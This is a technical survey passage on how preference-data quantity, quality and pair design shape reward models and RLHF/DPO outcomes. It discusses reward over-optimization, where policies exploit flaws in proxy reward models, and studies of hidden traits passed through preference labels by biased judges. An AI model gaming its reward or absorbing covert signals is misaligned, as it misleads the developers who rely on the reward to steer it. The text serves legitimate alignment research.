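During tuning, a policy comes to favor the responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much harm this does. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This score is called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized against each proxy using reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

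As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-N sampling: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α sets how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's mistakes outweigh the gains. With best-of-N sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

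More labels raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the over-optimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimization.

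### A ceiling on the gain from M comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula that includes the number of labels. They imagine a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much the answers to different prompts overlap. The developer chooses M pairs without knowing their rewards, collects the labels, and tunes a policy within a KL budget of K. The starting policy picks relevant responses without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. The gain is how far the tuned policy's average reward rises above that. With natural logarithms throughout,

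gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The KL budget and the dataset each set a limit, and the lower one applies. The limit from the KL budget comes from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the tuned policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. The proof applies it as follows:

1. Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the tuned policy, f averages t × gain.
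2. Under the starting policy, the reward is a random draw from the normal distribution, so e^f averages at most e^(t²σ²/2).
3. The inequality then gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The square root reflects how rare very good responses are. In a normal distribution, responses become rarer at an increasing rate the further they are above the average, so each further improvement requires a larger change in the policy's probabilities.

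The limit from the dataset follows from counting the responses that the labels cover:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward remains μ, and the policy can gain only by choosing among the compared ones.
2. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. The gain can't exceed Z, the average lead over μ of the best relevant one, or zero if none is better than μ.
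3. Before averaging, e^(t × lead of the best) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × lead) over all the relevant compared responses. Its average is therefore at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2).
4. Taking logarithms gives t × gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. This is the earlier inequality with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same method gives a limit of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

In the second argument, the number of candidates limits the gain, so the ceiling would be the same even if the developer learned the exact reward of every compared response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes a similar point about DPO, which has no direct way to raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the comparisons.

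With M comparisons, a developer can get fairly close to the ceiling by comparing every pair of about √(2M) responses once and choosing the highest-ranked relevant response. For large datasets and KL budgets, this gains about σ√(2 min(K, ln(p√(2M)))), which is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M. Bradley–Terry noise in the labels doesn't change this for large M, since each response is compared with many others and its win rate becomes reliable.

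| Comparisons | Ceiling if p = 1 | KL budget at which both limits are equal, p = 1 | Ceiling if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3σ | 5.3 | 0.6σ |
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 | 1.5σ |
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 | 2.5σ |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 12.2 | 3.3σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 14.5 | 3.9σ |

Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from about 4.5σ to 5.4σ, a 21% increase, if every response is relevant to every prompt and the KL budget is large enough not to matter. Another increase of the same size would take about 240 million comparisons. Extra labels help more when each response is relevant to few prompts. With p = 0.001, only about 20 of the responses in 10,000 comparisons are relevant to a typical prompt, and a hundredfold increase in labels raises the ceiling by 58%.

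The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow in line with ln(pM), or by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in comparisons. A smaller budget wastes some of the labels, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and drew 600 responses to each from a small language model, enough for 300 separate pairs per prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then picked the best of N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any N.

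They fitted four curves of the form a + b × f(M) to the results from ten dataset sizes. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was 0.992 for √(ln M), 0.990 for ln M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The good fit down to 600 comparisons suggests that the threshold of 2,000 in Gao and colleagues' experiments was specific to their models or setup.

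The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for this proxy they don't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, which have almost the same shape over this range. If both curves pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. Even at 300 million comparisons, the ln M curve would predict only 14% more improvement than the √(ln M) curve, so a developer setting a budget can use either. With noise-free labels, √(ln M) made significantly better predictions for the two larger proxies. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

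The researchers simulated all the labels. For the noisy ones, they drew winners at random using Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed about a third of the labels. People's errors may be less regular. The researchers also didn't train any policies. They either picked one stored response with best-of-N sampling or reweighted the stored responses by proxy score, which approximates the result of ideal tuning under a KL penalty. In both cases they found the peak using the gold reward, which a developer can't observe.

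The dataset grew by adding prompts, from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on 1,000, so more labels always came with more variety. A developer who collects more labels on the same prompts may see less improvement. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found evidence of this when they trained reward models on solutions to as many as 11,000 math questions. For a dataset of a given size, results were better when it covered more questions with fewer solutions each.

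The experiment supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation behind it. None of the labels compared responses to the 128 test prompts, so in the imagined pool they would have given no information about those responses. The proxies must have learned features that carry over from one prompt to another, which the theory represents only through p. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, but on the four prompts the researchers examined, the gold rewards had a longer tail on the low side.

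### Why the theory gives two different rates

When rewards are learned from known features, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's bound on the policy's shortfall drops to a tenth of its value with 100 times as many comparisons. The same increase raises the ceiling in the new formula by a fifth.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao measure how far the learned policy falls short of a fixed best policy. In their model, the same weights determine the reward of every response, so the policy's reward levels off as the estimates of those weights become accurate. Aouad and colleagues measure how much reward is attainable when each response has an independent reward and a label is evidence only about the pair it compares. More labels then allow more candidates to be compared, and the best of a larger group is usually slightly better.

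Both effects can occur in one project. With p = 1 and a KL budget of 5, the ceiling reaches its maximum of 3.2σ after 74 comparisons. Further labels can't raise it, but they can still help the developer find the best policy within the budget. The estimation bounds describe how quickly the remaining error shrinks.

The measured curve flattens more slowly than it would from estimation error alone. If a fixed set of features explained the reward, the gain from M comparisons should follow a − b/√M, a curve that Aouad and colleagues didn't try. On that curve, the last eightfold increase in their data, from 38,400 to 300,000 comparisons, would account for about 8% of the total rise. On the √(ln M) curve, which fits their results closely, it accounts for about 30%. Fitted to results exactly on the √(ln M) curve, a − b/√M would reach an R² of only about 0.89. The slower flattening may be because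 the set of useful features isn't fixed, and a reward model picks up finer distinctions as the data grows.

### What 15 million comparisons improve

Such finer distinctions emerged in the largest of these experiments. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and counted the one with more net votes as the winner. They measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

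| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a well-written answer that is off topic | Loss falls as a power law at every model size |
| Objective | Telling a correct math solution from a wrong one | Loss falls on every test for the 72B model, on some for the 7B model and on none for the 1.5B model |
| Subjective | Predicting which answer chatbot users preferred | No lasting improvement at any model size |

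Under a power law, each doubling of the data reduces the loss by about the same percentage. But on some harder objective tests, the 7B model's loss increased with more data. The number of comparisons needed to teach an objective skill therefore depends on the model, and a small model may not learn the skill no matter how many comparisons are used.

Later comparisons mainly improved the model's accuracy on pairs in which the shorter answer had won. Accuracy on these pairs started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When the longer answer had won, the model predicted the winner 82% of the time from early in training. Longer answers win more often on the forum, so the model relied on length at first and learned over most of its training when to disregard it.

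Style also explains part of the failure on subjective tests. As the models relied less on length and formatting, they agreed less with judges who like long, heavily formatted answers. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of the subjective tests, but neither improved with more comparisons. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the adjustment made little difference on the test set labeled by trained annotators.

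The best dataset size also varied with the judge. The researchers had the 72B reward model pick the best of 256 responses to each prompt on two public benchmarks, both judged by language models. On AlpacaEval, where the judge simply picks the better answer, results peaked at 600,000 comparisons. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, they kept improving until 10 million.

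Forum votes can also replace some of the labels a developer would otherwise need. The researchers trained the 72B model on three ordinary preference datasets, both directly and after training it on the forum comparisons. Each cell gives the model's accuracy without forum training, then with it.

| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer people preferred | 64.8% / 66.7% | 65.1% / 66.9% | 68.1% / 68.9% |
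| Which math solution is correct | 69.9% / 77.2% | 72.8% / 78.2% | 79.4% / 83.0% |
| Which program is correct | 60.8% / 69.3% | 67.3% / 70.2% | 72.2% / 73.5% |

7,000 comparisons after forum training gave better results on all three tests than 100,000 without it. The datasets come from different sources, so they differ in more than size. Even so, without forum training, a dataset more than a hundred times larger improved the prediction of people's preferences by only 3.4 percentage points.

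### Better labels or more labels

Wang and colleagues chose Stack Exchange after comparing three forums. A 7B model trained on 800,000 comparisons from a single forum scored 76.7% on a general benchmark for reward models with Stack Exchange, 66.1% with Quora and 59.5% with Reddit. A large increase in the number of comparisons therefore can't always make up for a worse source.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how much careful selection adds. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and checked them as follows:

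1. People checked a small set of comparisons, using search engines for facts and running code where needed.
2. The researchers trained a reward model, found the checked comparisons it got wrong, and retrieved similar ones from the unchecked pool.
3. Several language models relabeled the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts.
4. After eight rounds, the researchers filtered the remaining millions automatically, mainly by whether their labels agreed with the trained reward models.

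In tests on an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million comparisons, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the model trained only on the initial set. Adding checked comparisons kept improving it. After training on about 290,000 checked comparisons, an eight-billion-parameter reward model already did better on average than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Selecting those 290,000 required a far larger pool of comparisons and many human and machine judgments, which the figure does not count.

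A label's value depends heavily on how much work the judge does before choosing a response. Human checking contributed the most in the first round. It raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while relabeling by language models without human examples added only 0.1. In a separate test, annotators with detailed guidelines and tools raised the score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses.

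More data would make up for errors in the labels if the errors were independent. With 25% of labels reversed at random, the margin on each pair halves, so a developer needs about four times as many comparisons. But if labelers consistently favor the wrong kind of answer, the model only learns that preference more firmly from a larger dataset. The 12 million extra comparisons failed to help, which suggests that many of the errors were consistent. Liu and colleagues also found that the reward model improved further when they reversed the labels on many of the comparisons they had discarded and added these to the training data.

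Selecting comparisons also helps DPO. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied five public preference datasets. In four of them, only 70–80% of the labels matched an independent reward model's rankings. The researchers kept comparisons that had clear prompts and whose labels matched those rankings, then adjusted the mix of tasks. Their final dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 comparisons and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five. All eight models they tuned had a higher average score across 14 benchmarks with UltraMix.

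The number of comparisons for each skill still mattered. An earlier version with 170,000 comparisons barely beat TuluDPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, averaging 54.2 against 54.0, and did worse on coding and following instructions. Adding 17,000 comparisons on math and code raised the average to 55.4, and another 3,000, mostly requests for information and reasoning problems, raised it to 56.0. So 20,000 comparisons aimed at weak areas added 1.8 points, though removing about 100,000 others had not lowered the average.

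*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) found a similar pattern with difficult comparisons selected from one public dataset. Increasing the selection from 5% to 10% of the data raised a reward model's benchmark score from 0.63 to 0.71, but the improvement slowed once the selection exceeded 20%.

### When further training stops helping the policy

A better reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts with no new labels, using a fixed reward model to score the responses. The reward rose steadily, but results on math and coding improved quickly at first and then barely changed. Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4 percentage points for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9 for a 200-billion-parameter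 policy.

Later work found that additional prompts can even do harm. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that overall performance fell when they increased the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50%. They got better results by choosing difficult prompts that gave the model less opportunity to exploit the reward model. The plateau can be avoided, however. Asghari and colleagues collected new labels as the model trained and matched offline training with a tenth as many labels.

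Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on new comparisons withstand optimization equally well. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give a reason for caution about relying on such a measure. They trained language models to judge pairs of stories, some by reasoning first and others by giving only a verdict, and used the verdicts to tune policies with online DPO. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from that gold judge.

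When both the judge and the policy had four billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. The policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference. In a separate test, some partly trained reasoning judges produced better policies than the more accurate, fully trained one. A developer therefore can't tell from accuracy on stored comparisons alone whether more labels will improve the policy.

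For a narrow skill, a few thousand comparisons may be enough. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), models tuned with DPO on 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 comparisons satisfied 80.6%, 80.9% and 80.3% of the constraints in their instructions.

Past that point, further training can change behaviors the developer wanted to keep. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) used DPO to make a model resist attempts to talk it out of correct answers. As the dataset grew, this resistance soon leveled off, but the model became less and less willing to accept valid corrections. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, different tasks reached their best results with different amounts of preference data, and training beyond those amounts made the results worse. The developers therefore tried several dataset sizes and chose the one with the best overall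 balance.

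## What more comparisons cannot settle

When a learning curve flattens, the developer may need many more labels, or it may be impossible to identify the preference from that kind of comparison. Chance errors in the judges' choices average out as the dataset grows, but ambiguity remains if two different preferences would lead to the same choice on every pair. A million more pairs of the same kind will then fit both preferences equally well.

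### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Bradley–Terry training produces scores even when no set of scores can explain the judges' choices. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar work out what those scores mean. They prove that, with unlimited data, training minimizes

average over compared pairs of KL(true win probability ‖ predicted win probability)

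and therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences. Each pair counts in proportion to how often judges compared it, so the result depends on which pairs the developer chose.

Suppose a list has three responses, A, B and C, and the better response in every pair wins 75% of the time. As with the constant-error list of sixteen responses, no Bradley–Terry scores fit. Scores that match the results for A–B and B–C imply that A beats C 90% of the time. Training has to compromise, and even unlimited labels lead to different compromises:

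| Pairs that judges compared most | Predicted win rate, A over B and B over C | Predicted win rate, A over C |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 68% | 82% |
| A–B and B–C, each 100 times as often as A–C | 75% | 90% |
| A–C, 100 times as often as either of the others | 63% | 75% |

All three fits rank the responses correctly and misestimate only the gaps between them. When preferences are circular, the choice of pairs to compare can even change which response ranks first.

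Pukdee and colleagues tested this by simulating preferences that don't fit the model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the scores, measured against the closest Bradley–Terry model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in predicted win probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. With preferences that did fit the model, the average error in win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

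### Margin and connectivity

When the model does fit, two properties of the data affect how quickly training produces the right order. One is the margin, which Pukdee and colleagues measure as the difference between two responses' true scores. Training ranks a pair correctly whenever the error in its estimate of the margin is smaller than the margin itself, so a rough estimate is enough when the margin is wide.

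The other is connectivity, or how well the comparisons link the responses to each other. Imagine two short answers, A and B, and two long ones, C and D. Judges compare A with B and C with D, but never a short answer with a long one. If A leads B by 1 and C leads D by 1, these two sets of scores fit equally well:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of scores | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Another set | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

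More labels make the estimates of the two leads more precise but do not show whether A or C is best. If a policy picks the top-scoring response, its choice would depend on an accident of training.

Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity by looking for the two candidate score functions that are hardest to tell apart:

connectivity = smallest value of (average squared disagreement on compared pairs) / (variance of their disagreement over test responses)

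The two sets of scores above make the same predictions for every compared pair, so connectivity is zero. If 1% of comparisons, spread evenly, match a short answer with a long one, connectivity rises to 0.04. If all six pairs are compared equally often, it rises to about 2.7. The researchers' bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to connectivity, so it is 67 times lower when all pairs are compared equally often than when 1% of comparisons match a short answer with a long one.

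They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all the models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and responses.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
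| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy varied by eight points even though the number of comparisons was the same each time. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, which may explain why they connect poorly to general instructions. Connectivity doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy, since HH-RLHF has higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy.

### One score for people who disagree

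Judges can disagree without making mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Raters preferred opposite responses on 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Length was a cause in about four in ten of these disagreements, and a prompt with several reasonable readings was a cause in about one in five. Errors in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second. Reward models still predicted a clear winner on the disputed pairs, much as they did when raters agreed.

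Aiyer and Shao point out that majority preference can differ from average benefit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. A label records which response someone chose, but not how much the choice matters to them. When raters differ in ways the dataset doesn't record, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores, or average win rates.

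The result can be an answer that few people want. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups of readers and summaries of three lengths:

| Reward to each group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

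Two problems with DPO remain even with unlimited data. In one example, medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but DPO favors them because they beat each of the other kinds 50.3% of the time. In another, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses DPO ranks higher.

Mixed labeling instructions have a similar effect. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time. The rate was 4% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

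Richer features don't remove the conflict between raters either. Dong (2026) proves in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model's excess loss splits exactly into two parts. Richer features shrink the part that comes from overlooking differences between responses, but they enlarge the part that comes from conflicting raters, because the model can now distinguish more comparisons that no single score can satisfy.

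Anonymous labels can't even show what kind of disagreement a developer faces. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three situations that all produce a 50–50 split:

| Reason for the split | Same rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Raters choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal groups have fixed, opposite tastes | 0% | 0% |
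| No one has a preference, and forced choices are random | 50% | 100% |

A developer might average the labels in the first situation, personalize the model in the second, and clarify the question in the third. To tell the situations apart, a developer needs both to repeat questions, which shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, and to offer a "no preference" option, which shows how many choices were forced.

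In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could usually tell which response was appropriate from 512 ordinary labels per pair, plus at most 64 repeated judgments and 64 labels with the extra option. Their formal guarantee for the same case requires about 36,000 ordinary labels and 9,000 repeats per pair, so the simulations are the better guide.

### When honesty and hedging always go together

A reward model reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else to one number, as Lambert points out. If two of these features always occur together in the data, the labels can't show which one the judges wanted.

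Suppose a developer wants a model to admit when it doesn't know something, and collects 10,000 comparisons on questions such as when an obscure theater opened. In every pair, one response is honest and hedged ("I'm not sure, but I don't think I have that date") and the other confidently invents a fact ("It opened in 1843"). Judges choose the honest response 75% of the time. If the score is a weighted sum of honesty and hedging, the two weights must add up to about 1.1, the score difference that gives a 75% win rate. With 10,000 labels, the developer knows this sum to within about 0.05, but can't tell from the data how much of it comes from honesty and how much from hedging.

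| Weight on honesty | Weight on hedging | Honest and hedged beats invented and confident | Honest and plain beats invented and hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.1 | 75% | 25% |

All three reward models fit the 10,000 labels equally well. The third would teach the policy to write "It may have opened around 1843", which is an invented date with a hedge. A training method that penalizes large weights would choose the even split, but because of the penalty rather than the judges' labels. For a linear score, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how the features vary together across the compared pairs. Here it is zero, and a million more pairs of the same kind would not change it.

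The developer can instead ask judges to compare "I don't know" with "It may have opened around 1843". If judges care only about honesty, the plain admission wins 75% of the time, and if they care only about hedging, it wins 25%. A majority vote over nine independent judgments picks the right explanation with 95% confidence. Comparing a hedged admission with a plain one would also work, but it takes about 40 judgments because the predicted win rates, 75% and 50%, are closer together.

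Nine labels are only enough to choose between the two extremes. With 100 separating pairs, the developer could estimate the weight on honesty to within about 0.23. These pairs should cover many prompts, since a real model may treat hedging differently on different subjects. They may also need extra weight in training, because nine examples among 10,000 could have little effect on a short run.

When features overlap only partly, ordinary data will eventually separate them. If honesty and hedging pointed to different responses in 1% of pairs, 10,000 random comparisons would include about 100 that distinguish the two. This may be how Wang and colleagues' reward models learned to rely less on length. Tests after training can reveal which feature a model has learned, but if the comparisons never separate the two, the developer still has to add pairs that do.

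### Different rewards, same choices

Choosing better pairs can't distinguish two rewards that predict the same choice on every pair a judge could see. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines the feasible set as all the rewards that fit the available feedback equally well. This set can be large when an agent acts over many steps and judges compare complete runs.

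Suppose an agent collects sources and then writes a report. One reward gives 10 points for a correct report and nothing for anything else. Another gives 4 points for collecting the sources, then 6 more for a correct report or −4 for a wrong one. Under both, every complete run earns 10 points if the report is right and 0 if it is wrong, so judges who compare complete runs would make the same choices. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping, and it doesn't alter which policy is best.

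Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and compare complete runs, unlimited comparisons leave only two ambiguities in the reward: potential shaping, and the rewards for steps the agent can't reach. Neither affects which policy is best in the same environment. But if the environment changes, the agent may be able to take steps whose rewards the comparisons never constrained. For example, comparisons collected before an agent could send email don't constrain the reward for sending it.

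Judges can reveal more by comparing fragments of runs. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons determine the reward of every possible step if judges can compare fragments of any length, including an empty one. Equal-length fragments aren't enough, as an argument in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows. Adding one point to the reward for every step raises both fragments' totals equally, so the judges' choices stay the same. But if the agent can decide when to stop, the extra point rewards it for prolonging the run.

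Perfectly reliable judges leave more ambiguity than noisy ones. If judges never err, their comparisons of three outcomes reveal only the order, and scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the same order as 0, 1 and 10. The difference matters when an agent must choose between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best or worst. The two options are equally good under the first set of scores, but the gamble is worth five times as much as the middle outcome under the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of errors shows how far apart the scores are. This works only if judges' errors follow the model, and Skalse and colleagues warn that real data rarely fits such assumptions perfectly.

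### Hidden signals in the labels

A judge's preferences can also influence a model through text that seems unrelated to them. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this with sequences of numbers:

1. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, wrote five continuations of each number sequence.
2. Another copy acted as the judge, with an instruction that it loved a certain animal. The researchers measured how much this instruction changed the log-probability of each continuation, compared with a neutral instruction.
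3. They labeled the continuation with the largest increase as the winner and the one with the smallest as the loser.
4. They trained the neutral copy with DPO on up to 30,000 of these pairs.

They then asked the trained model to choose its favorite of five animals, using 50 versions of the question. One control model learned from a neutral judge's labels, and another from the biased judge's labels with winners and losers reversed. The shifts below are changes in a preference score computed from the model's log-probabilities for the five answers.

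| Judge's animal | Shift with the judge's labels | Shift with reversed labels | Questions on which the judge's labels gave a stronger preference than reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 52% |

The opposite shifts for cats and lions are good evidence that the labels carried the preference, since the two models trained on the same text. The panda result is close to chance. The 50 questions are variations on one question put to the same trained model, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

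The transfer was much less consistent when the judge gave its verdicts in text. When the judge's bias came only from its instruction, its labels produced a stronger preference than reversed labels on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the effect went the wrong way. With a judge trained to love the animal, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%. Most preference datasets use text verdicts, so the stronger results don't show how large the risk is in ordinary tuning.

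Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that subtracting a neutral judge's score removes what all judges have in common, which made up at least 96% of the judges' effect in their experiments. They instead used the judge's full score as the reward in reinforcement learning. They detected transfer in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, animal and type of text. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and sampled answers rarely changed. In two combinations, they removed only the part of the reward on which two judges with different favorite animals disagreed, and the transfer disappeared.

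Like any consistent bias, such a signal wouldn't average out with more labels from the same judge. Reading the responses wouldn't reveal it either, since the numbers look ordinary. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which suggests using such a judge as a precaution, though that may not always be enough. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used one model to select pairs that favored a hidden trait from a preference dataset, and DPO on those pairs also shifted four unrelated models toward the trait. The paper's method could recover prompts describing the trait from the selected data, so a developer may be able to check for some hidden signals.

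### Better pairs, several raters and richer feedback

Developers often build pairs by drawing N responses and matching the best with either the worst or a random one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N widens margins but reduces connectivity, because winners cluster at the top and judges rarely compare middling responses. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce, and a smaller one when labels are plentiful and generating responses is the main cost.

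Changing N won't separate honesty from hedging if the language model almost never produces one without the other. The developer has to create responses that show only one of the two, by prompting for them or by editing existing responses. The Bradley–Terry model is guaranteed to fit when the winner and loser are independent given the prompt, but an edited copy depends on the original, so edited pairs lose that guarantee. Pukdee and colleagues treat such pairs as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit, though they don't show that it must fail.

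Recording who gave each label helps address disagreement among raters. Shirali and colleagues use two labels from the same person to correct DPO approximately toward the average reward. If every group of users labels every pair, a DPO-style method can find the best policy for that average, but the researchers prove that any such method can learn only from pairs on which all groups agree. Training a separate reward model for each group avoids this limit but takes more resources. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a result showing that pairwise labels can't identify unknown groups, and that identifying them requires raters to rank at least three responses.

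A reward model can also output a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on the mixed HH-RLHF labels without indicating which were about harm. They then judged each response by the low end of its range, which penalizes answers that some raters might strongly reject. On jailbreak prompts, this method scored harmful answers higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for the ordinary reward model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

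Richer feedback can settle some questions that a choice between two responses leaves open. Lambert lists written critiques and labels on individual words or passages as alternatives, but notes that they are harder to collect and that developers don't use them much. In the theater example, a judge who marks the invented date as the problem gives evidence about honesty that none of the 10,000 choices contains. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of feedback reduces ambiguity whenever each rules out some rewards that the other allows. But most of the kinds they study leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so they suggest collecting feedback in several environments.

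## Why a small dataset can change behavior quickly

A few thousand comparisons can visibly change how a model answers, even though the formula for learning a reward from 4,000 features gives a requirement of hundreds of thousands. The usual explanation is that the model has already learned to imitate experts, salespeople, comedians and cranks from its pretraining text, so tuning only has to make one manner the default. The number of comparisons needed then depends mainly on how many existing tendencies there are to choose from, and much less on how complicated the chosen one is.

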